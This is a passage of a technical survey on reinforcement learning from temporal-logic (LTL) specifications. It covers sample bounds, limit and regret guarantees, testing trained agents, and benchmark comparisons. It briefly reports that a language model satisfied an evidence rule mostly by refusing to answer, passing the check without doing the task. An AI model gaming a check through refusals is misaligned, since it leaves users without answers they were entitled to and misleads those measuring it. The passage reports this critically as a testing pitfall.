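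How useful the result is depends on the ranges. Suppose the robot has worked for 100,000 steps without a spill, which gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.00003 on the probability of a spill per step. If the range runs from 0 to this limit at every step, the worst-case probability of satisfying G ¬spill is still 0, because the spill probability could equal the upper limit at every step and the robot never stops. The designer needs to know that spills are impossible from some point on, or set a deadline.

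### How many samples reachability and recurrence need

Wagner and colleagues give bounds that are optimal up to constants and logarithmic factors. They assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Each bound is a number of samples per state–action pair:

- For reaching or avoiding a set of states, about B/ε².
- For visiting a set infinitely often, about 1/p + B/ε².

The symbols have the following meanings.

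- ε is the permitted shortfall from the best satisfaction probability.
- B is an upper bound on the *transient time*, the expected number of steps before a run enters a set of states that it keeps revisiting forever. The maximum is over all starting states and all deterministic policies that use only the current state.
- p is a lower bound on the probability of any possible *internal* transition, one that stays inside a maximal end component and belongs to an action that can never lead out of it.

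Suppose a robot settles within 50 steps on average, whatever it does, and the tolerance is 0.01. Then B = 50 and ε = 0.01, so B/ε² is 500,000. The term 1/p adds only 1,000 samples if p is 0.001, but it adds a million and becomes the larger term if p is one in a million. For a general formula, these quantities refer to the product MDP, since the automaton affects where runs settle.

B can be large even if good policies settle quickly, because the maximum includes bad policies. In the hall with two buttons, every policy takes 1/p steps on average to leave. B is therefore a million when p is one in a million, which is why reachability needs so many samples there.

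The extra term for recurrence covers rare events that B misses. Suppose the robot must satisfy G F dock and can choose between a lift and a storeroom. With probability 0.5, the lift takes it to a dock where it can stay forever, and otherwise to a dead end. The storeroom has a sticky door to another dock. Each push opens the door with probability β, and after docking the robot returns to the storeroom and pushes again.

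If β is 0, the robot never docks in the storeroom, so it should take the lift. If β is positive, however small, the robot docks there infinitely often with probability 1, so it should choose the storeroom. In both cases it has settled as soon as it enters the storeroom, so B is small. To choose correctly, the learner must find out whether the door ever opens, which takes about 1/p samples if p is the smallest positive value that β can have.

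If the task were reachability, a similar door would lead to a goal from which the robot does not return. Entering the storeroom would then no longer count as settling, and B would include the long wait for the door. Under average reward, a door that opens once in a million pushes hardly matters, because docking so rarely earns almost nothing. Under recurrence, docking infinitely often earns full credit however rarely it happens, so the learner cannot ignore the door.

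The learner needs to see each internal transition only once, so the term 1/p is not divided by ε². With 100 states, 4 actions and p = 0.001, about 13,600 samples per state-action pair are enough to reveal all internal transitions with 95 per cent confidence. A designer who already knows the structure can skip this sampling, since the algorithm uses it only to find the end components.

An earlier bound by Voloshin and others (2022) was about 1/p_min + |S|²B/ε⁴. With 100 states and ε = 0.01, its second term is 100 million times as large as B/ε². Here p_min is the smallest of all transition probabilities, whereas p excludes transitions out of an end component.

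The designer has to supply B to the algorithm, and needs p to know when the guarantee holds. If neither is known, Wagner and colleagues run the algorithm repeatedly with more samples N per pair, setting B to N^(1/4) and ε to N^(−1/4). This gives B = 10 and ε = 0.1 at 10,000 samples, and B = 100 and ε = 0.01 at 100 million. The guess for B eventually exceeds the true value, and with probability 1 the shortfall tends to 0, but this guarantee holds only in the limit and doesn't bound the number of samples needed.

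### Guarantees in the limit

In 2024, Le and colleagues proved that learning can converge to the optimum for every LTL formula, using a translation to average reward. The later staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues converges to the optimum for reachability without a translation into rewards. In stage k, it sets its guess for the smallest transition probability, its tolerance and its permitted probability of failure all to 1/2ᵏ. At the end of each stage, it computes a policy from all the data so far.

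1. At some stage, the guess falls to or below the true smallest probability. For a true value of 0.001 this is stage 10, since 1/2¹⁰ is about 0.00098. From then on, the assumption behind the PAC guarantee is correct, and each stage with enough simulations produces a policy within its tolerance, except with the permitted probability of failure.
2. There are finitely many deterministic policies that use only the current state, so there is a smallest gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy of this kind has to be optimal.
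3. As in the average-reward algorithm, the permitted failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

Therefore, with probability 1, every policy after some stage is optimal. This is stronger than convergence of the satisfaction probabilities, which would allow the policies to improve forever without becoming optimal. But the learner cannot tell when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the smallest transition probability and on the gap.

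Palasamudram and colleagues prove that the gap is at least (2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|), where D is the largest common denominator needed to write the outcome probabilities of an action as fractions. For 10 states, 2 actions and D = 10, the tolerance falls below this bound only at stage 193. The number of simulations per stage is just as impractical, because it has to allow for a transition that appears in a single simulation with a probability as low as (μ · p_k / |A|)^|S|, where μ is the rate of random exploration and p_k the current guess. At stage 10, with μ = 0.1, 4 actions and 10 states, this probability is less than 10⁻⁴⁶.

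The experiments used a modified implementation with practical sample sizes, with ten trials on each of nine standard models. The policies typically became optimal by stage 2, long before the bounds converged. In a model of the dining philosophers, a classic problem about processes that share resources, the bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

At stage 2, the guess for the smallest probability, the tolerance and the permitted probability of failure are all 0.25, so the guarantee would be weak even if the guess were correct. The early success therefore shows that good policies were easy to find in these models, which a designer could not have inferred from the theorem.

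### Regret

A limit guarantee does not describe performance during training. Regret measures this performance by summing, over all episodes, the difference between the best satisfaction probability and that of the policy in use. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives a "regret-free" algorithm for LTL, meaning that its average regret per episode tends to 0.

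Palasamudram and colleagues object that such a guarantee lets a learner use non-optimal policies infinitely often. For example, a learner could use an optimal policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where it uses one that always fails. It would use the failing policy 1,000 times in the first million episodes, so its average regret would be at most 0.001. That average would keep falling even though the learner never stopped using the failing policy.

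The objection is correct, but regret also accounts for failures during learning, which the staged guarantee leaves out. The staged algorithm is guaranteed to produce good policies at the end of its stages, but its simulations keep taking random actions at the rate μ. These actions are harmless in a simulator, but if the robot learns in a real building, the failures along the way also affect its owner.

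### Which guarantee is available

| Objective | What the designer must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary formula | nothing about the probabilities | PAC |
| Any other LTL formula | nothing about the probabilities | no PAC guarantee; convergence in the limit |
| Discounted reward, or LTL with expiring operators | nothing about the probabilities | PAC for that objective, but not for the original formula |
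| Safety or co-safety | B | PAC, with about B/ε² samples per state–action pair |
| Recurrence | B and p | PAC, with about 1/p + B/ε² samples per state–action pair |
| Recurrence, learning from ordinary runs | a mixing time T | PAC, with about \|S\|³\|A\|T³/ε⁴ samples in total |
| Any omega-regular property | which transitions are possible | the states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1, without sampling |
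| Any omega-regular property | a range for each transition probability | the best worst-case satisfaction probability, computed exactly |

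## Testing a trained agent against its specification

The guarantees for finite training describe learning algorithms. To test one trained policy, a designer can run it many times and check each trace with the formula's automaton. Every run is finite, so what the runs can establish depends on the formula's class.

### What finite runs can establish

When a run stops, the automaton shows whether the formula is satisfied, violated or still undecided. The share of runs that satisfy the formula gives a lower estimate of the satisfaction probability, and one minus the share that violate it gives an upper estimate.

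| Requirement | Possible verdicts | What the runs bound |
|---|---|---|
| "deliver by step 100" | satisfied, violated | the satisfaction probability itself |
| G ¬spill | violated, undecided | from above only |
| F goal | satisfied, undecided | from below only |
| (¬spill) U goal | all three | from both sides |
| G ¬spill ∧ G F dock | violated, undecided | from above only |
| G F dock, F G dock | undecided | nothing |

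Suppose the robot completes 300 test episodes without a spill. If the probability of a spill per episode were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The designer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the spill probability per episode is at most about 1 per cent. A single spill would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent. Both limits depend on the episodes being independent and on their starting positions and requests resembling those the robot will meet in use.

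The limit applies only to episodes of the tested length. A robot that spills with probability 0.00001 at each step has about a 1 per cent chance of a spill in 1,000 steps, so it could pass this test. Over a million steps, its chance of a spill is 99.995 per cent. To show that the risk over a million steps is below 1 per cent, the designer needs 300 clean runs of a million steps each. Many short runs can replace them only if the risk per step stays constant. It may change if, for example, the battery runs low after several hours.

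Co-safety specifications do not have this problem. If the robot delivers in all 300 episodes, the designer can say with the same confidence that it satisfies F goal with probability at least 0.99, because a delivery satisfies F goal whatever happens later.

### Substitutes for measuring liveness

No finite run can show whether an agent satisfies G F dock (dock infinitely often), so researchers most often report the number of accepting visits in a fixed time. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, for example, counts completed accepting cycles over 1,000 steps. This count is misleading both as a test measure and as a reward, because a robot that docks 20 times early on and then never again scores higher than one that keeps docking every 100 steps.

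Visit counts are also hard to compare between formulas. For F G dock, every step at the dock can count as a visit, but for "visit the dock and the desk again and again", each visit requires a round trip between the two.

*SpecRLBench* averages accepting visits only over runs without a violation. On recurrence formulas in a world of coloured zones, an older method called GCRL-LTL averaged 30 accepting visits, but that average excludes the 46 per cent of its runs that entered a forbidden zone. A method can also have a low violation rate and still make little progress. On persistence formulas for a simulated robot arm, the three methods tested had violation rates between 0 and 18 per cent but averaged only about one accepting visit per run.

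To measure persistence, *DeepLTL* (2024) reports how long the agent stays in the target region after committing to remain there. On the task "eventually stay in the blue zone forever", its agent stayed for 563 steps on average, compared with 266 for GCRL-LTL. That average could mean that the agent always leaves after about 563 steps, or that it stays for 1,000 steps in half the runs and 126 in the others. The share of runs in which the agent never left would distinguish these cases.

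For testing recurrence, the longest gap between visits is more useful than the number of visits. The owner can compare this gap with the longest one the task allows, which amounts to testing a safety requirement that a finite run can refute.

### How well agents follow new formulas

Most recent tests check whether a single neural policy can follow formulas it did not see in training. *DeepLTL* trains such a policy on short random sequences of subgoals, where each subgoal has some label sets to reach and others to avoid. Completing a sequence earns a reward of 1, and meeting a forbidden label set earns −1 and ends the episode. For a new formula, *DeepLTL* builds a Büchi automaton, lists the paths to its accepting cycles, and follows the path with the highest estimated value.

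The agent was tested on 16 co-safety formulas, with five training runs and 500 episodes per run. Its success rates were 0.97 to 1.00 in a grid of letters, 0.90 to 0.98 for a simulated robot among coloured zones, and 0.86 to 1.00 in a plane with overlapping regions. In the letter grid, it reached 12 letters in order 98 per cent of the time, although it had trained on sequences of at most three subgoals.

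Averages over random layouts can hide difficult cases. In one deliberately hard layout, the agent had to reach a green or yellow zone without first entering a blue one, and also visit a magenta zone. GCRL-LTL headed for green without accounting for the blue zone and succeeded 9 per cent of the time. *DeepLTL*'s agent chose yellow and succeeded 80 per cent, well below its rates on random layouts.

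A large number of episodes can also make results look more certain than they are. On one formula, *DeepLTL* reports a success rate of 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.06 between training runs. Treating the 2,500 episodes as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.01, but the margin is about 0.07 when each of the five policies counts as one observation. In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) therefore treat each trained policy as one observation. Their faster software makes this practical by training ten policies with one method in under four minutes instead of 13.4 hours. A designer who wants to use a particular policy still has to test it, because the average over training runs describes the training method.

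*SpecRLBench* compares five methods, with five training runs and 100 trajectories per run. It separates formulas like those in training from unseen ones, and groups by type the requirements that never end. Response formulas have the form "every visit to blue is followed by a visit to green". The table gives results for the coloured zones. Each formula in the last three rows also forbids some zones.

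| Formulas | DeepLTL: success or visits | DeepLTL: violations | GenZ-LTL: success or visits | GenZ-LTL: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-safety, as in training | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Co-safety, unseen | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Response | 44 visits | 0.32 | 56 visits | 0.05 |
| Recurrence | 45 visits | 0.34 | 55 visits | 0.04 |
| Persistence | 7,039 visits | 0.17 | 8,042 visits | 0.04 |

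*SpecRLBench* attributes the higher violation rates in the last three rows to the difficulty of staying safe for longer. The length of the runs alone may explain the increase. The persistence runs must have lasted more than 8,000 steps, since an agent can make at most one accepting visit per step. If the recurrence runs were as long, DeepLTL's violation rate of 0.34 would correspond to a risk of about 0.00005 per step. Its risk was higher on unseen co-safety formulas, at about 0.0002 per step over runs of roughly 600 steps.

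Time limits affect the co-safety results too. On unseen formulas in the letter grid, DeepLTL satisfied the formula in 70 per cent of runs and violated it in 3 per cent, while the other 27 per cent were undecided when the 75 steps ran out. Another method, RAD-embeddings, satisfied 79 per cent and violated 11 per cent, so it is better with a 75-step deadline. Without a deadline, DeepLTL's success rate could be from 70 to 97 per cent and that of RAD-embeddings from 79 to 89 per cent, so these runs do not show which is better.

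*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo and Işık, 2025) introduced GenZ-LTL, which had the best results in most of these comparisons. GenZ-LTL treats the forbidden label sets as a hard constraint and pursues one subgoal at a time, which is a weakness when an early choice affects a later subgoal. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* tests this in a world where entering a purple zone makes all green zones disappear. On three formulas there, GenZ-LTL succeeded 49 to 65 per cent of the time, DeepLTL 78 to 89 per cent, and StructLTL, a newer method that takes later subgoals into account, 92 to 94 per cent.

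The choice of benchmark therefore affects which method looks best, and the main benchmarks come from researchers who developed some of the competing methods. Guo worked on the method GenZ-LTL and the benchmark *SpecRLBench*, and Jackermeier worked on the methods DeepLTL and StructLTL and the benchmark *Jaxolotl*. Jackermeier and colleagues implemented six methods in one framework to make comparisons fairer. They found that methods that reason about the whole task perform worse as the number of propositions grows. The methods that cope better use only the next subgoal and rely on environment-specific simplifications of observations.

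Ansarifard and colleagues tested a sequence-model agent that learns from recorded trajectories. Its training loss combines the usual next-token prediction error with a penalty, weighted by a parameter α, for generating trajectories that are likely to violate a temporal logic formula. In a grid with bombs, they tested G ¬bomb and G ¬bomb ∧ F goal on two models, with three training runs per setting.

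| Model | Formula | Satisfied without penalty | Satisfied with best α | Reached goal with best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | G ¬bomb | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decision Transformer | G ¬bomb ∧ F goal | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trajectory Transformer | G ¬bomb | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Trajectory Transformer | G ¬bomb ∧ F goal | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Decision Transformer scored perfectly only at α = 0.8, the highest value tested. At α = 0.6, it avoided every bomb but never reached the goal, so it satisfied the safety formula every time but always failed the combined one. The Trajectory Transformer improved mainly on safety.

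### Beyond grids and simulated zones

These benchmarks test navigation and reaching more than realistic work. *SpecRLBench* includes wheeled and four-legged robots, camera images and moving zones, and success rates fall as these make the task harder. Its robot arm only has to reach or avoid coloured regions, without grasping anything. StructLTL was also tested in a simulated warehouse, where an agent carries crates and vases between regions. On five of the formulas, it succeeded 84 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 67 per cent for DeepLTL. Cloete and colleagues add robot-arm manipulation and navigation with several drones. Wang and colleagues evaluated cloth folding, but they used human demonstrations and tested only the requirement of reaching a goal.

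Researchers have also tested language-model agents against temporal formulas. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) ran seven models 360 times each on tasks that require calling software tools in a prescribed way. They wrote rules such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation". As in LTLf, a program can decide whether a run satisfied this rule once the task ends.

The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies. Average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. Most models chose the right tools and called them the right number of times, but often in the wrong order. They passed between 11 and 69 per cent of the checks on the overall order of calls.

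Agents could answer correctly without complying with the specification. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94 per cent of runs but passed only 15 per cent of the ordering checks. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.87, but answered correctly only 43 per cent of the time.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as half of the reward when training a small language model with reinforcement learning. The model's average compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13 to 57 per cent. The tools were artificial arithmetic functions, so these results may not hold for tools that fail or return ambiguous answers.

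Other work covers simulated household tasks and Minecraft. In *LogicGuard* (2025), an automaton checks a language model's actions against LTL constraints in both settings.

### Wrong labels

An agent can pass every test and still fail at its task if the labels are wrong. How much damage a labelling error does depends on the class of the formula:

- For G ¬spill, every missed spill hides a violation. If the detector misses nine spills in ten, 300 episodes without a detected spill show only that the real spill rate is below about 10 per cent.
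- For F goal, one false "goal" label counts as success. If false labels occur with probability 0.001 per step, a robot that wanders for 1,000 steps appears to succeed 63 per cent of the time.
- For G F dock, the same rate of false "dock" labels makes a robot that never docks appear to satisfy the formula with probability 1.

Such errors appear as differences between the recorded trace and what people see on video or in the building. A designer can measure them by having people independently label a sample of recordings, including some where the detector reported no spill, since checking only detected spills would not reveal missed ones. The recordings should come from the trained policy, because training may have led the robot to places where the detector fails, such as the dark carpet where the detector misses coffee.

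Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, call it unrealistic to assume that correct labels are available. Their agent learns to recognise the propositions in images while it learns to follow co-safety formulas. It receives a reward of 1 when the trace becomes a good prefix, −1 when it becomes a bad prefix, and 0 otherwise. In a Minecraft-like grid and a continuous navigation task, it performed about as well as an agent with the true labels. However, these rewards still require success and failure to be recognised correctly. On a real robot, a person could do this without labelling every step, but a mistaken verdict could teach the agent the wrong labels.

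### Rules satisfied by avoiding the situation

A formula can be true because the situation it regulates never arises, which is called vacuous satisfaction. For example, the robot can satisfy G (¬call ∨ F goal), "every call is followed by a delivery", by staying where calls cannot reach it. A high satisfaction rate with few calls is a warning sign, so a test report should state how many calls the robot received.

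In an experiment on questions about software code, Elkoussy and Perez found that a model can satisfy a rule by refusing to answer. One rule required every file name or identifier in an answer to have appeared in a tool's output. A refusal contains none of these, so it satisfies the rule. When instructed to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, Gemma-4-31B satisfied the rule in 13 per cent of runs, up from 2 per cent. Most of the additional compliant answers were refusals, and only 3 per cent of its runs satisfied the rule and gave a correct answer.

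If the agent controls the event that triggers a response, the designer can also require that event to occur. *SpecRLBench* does this in its response formulas, which combine "every visit to blue is followed by a visit to green" with "visit blue again and again". If the trigger is instead a call that other people make to a robot, the tester should make some calls too and compare the number sent with the number the robot recorded.

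### Formulas too coarse to guide learning

A formula can be correct but give the learner too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, illustrate this with an agent that has to pass through a middle region on its way to a goal. Part of that region is a trap it cannot leave. An agent that has learned only to reach the region may end up in the trap, even though other parts lead to the goal.

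The fault shows up as a low success rate on one subtask, so the check is to measure each subtask separately. Ambadkar and colleagues' program, AutoSpec, does this for tasks built from reach-and-avoid steps. It works with learning algorithms such as DiRL, which train a policy for each step. When a step's success rate is below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec tries four changes in turn:

1. Shrink the target region to the part that the agent has reached, and remove areas where it failed from the safe region.
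2. Add an intermediate goal.
3. Remove starting points from which the agent failed.
4. Add an alternative path through other regions in the specification.

It keeps the first change that raises the success rate above the threshold and then retrains the policies. In the example, it removes the trap from the middle region.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trajectory that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so a policy's success rate on the refined version is a lower bound on its success rate on the original. But the refined version may rule out the best policy. Even an impossible requirement is sound in this sense, since no trajectory satisfies it. The designer should therefore use the refined version for training and the original for the final test.

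### A correct formula for the wrong wish

The hardest fault to detect is a formula that does not express what the owner wants. Even when the labels are right and the agent satisfies the formula, the owner is still unhappy with the result. Elkoussy and Perez warn that perfect compliance with a harmful procedure does not make it safe. More test runs against the same formula cannot reveal this fault, because they all use the wrong standard.

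A designer can look for gaps in the formula before training by generating short traces from the automaton and asking the owner whether each is acceptable. One of the shortest traces that satisfy (¬spill) U goal begins with {goal, spill}, where the robot spills as it reaches the goal. If the owner rejects this trace, they have found a gap without running the robot. Traces that violate the formula are also useful. If the designer wrote F G dock instead of G F dock, the owner may object that the formula rejects a robot that docks every night and makes deliveries every day.

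After training, the owner should also watch some runs without seeing the automaton's verdicts, and judge whether the robot did the job. Any disagreement with the verdicts points to a problem in the labels, the formula or the owner's original description of the task.
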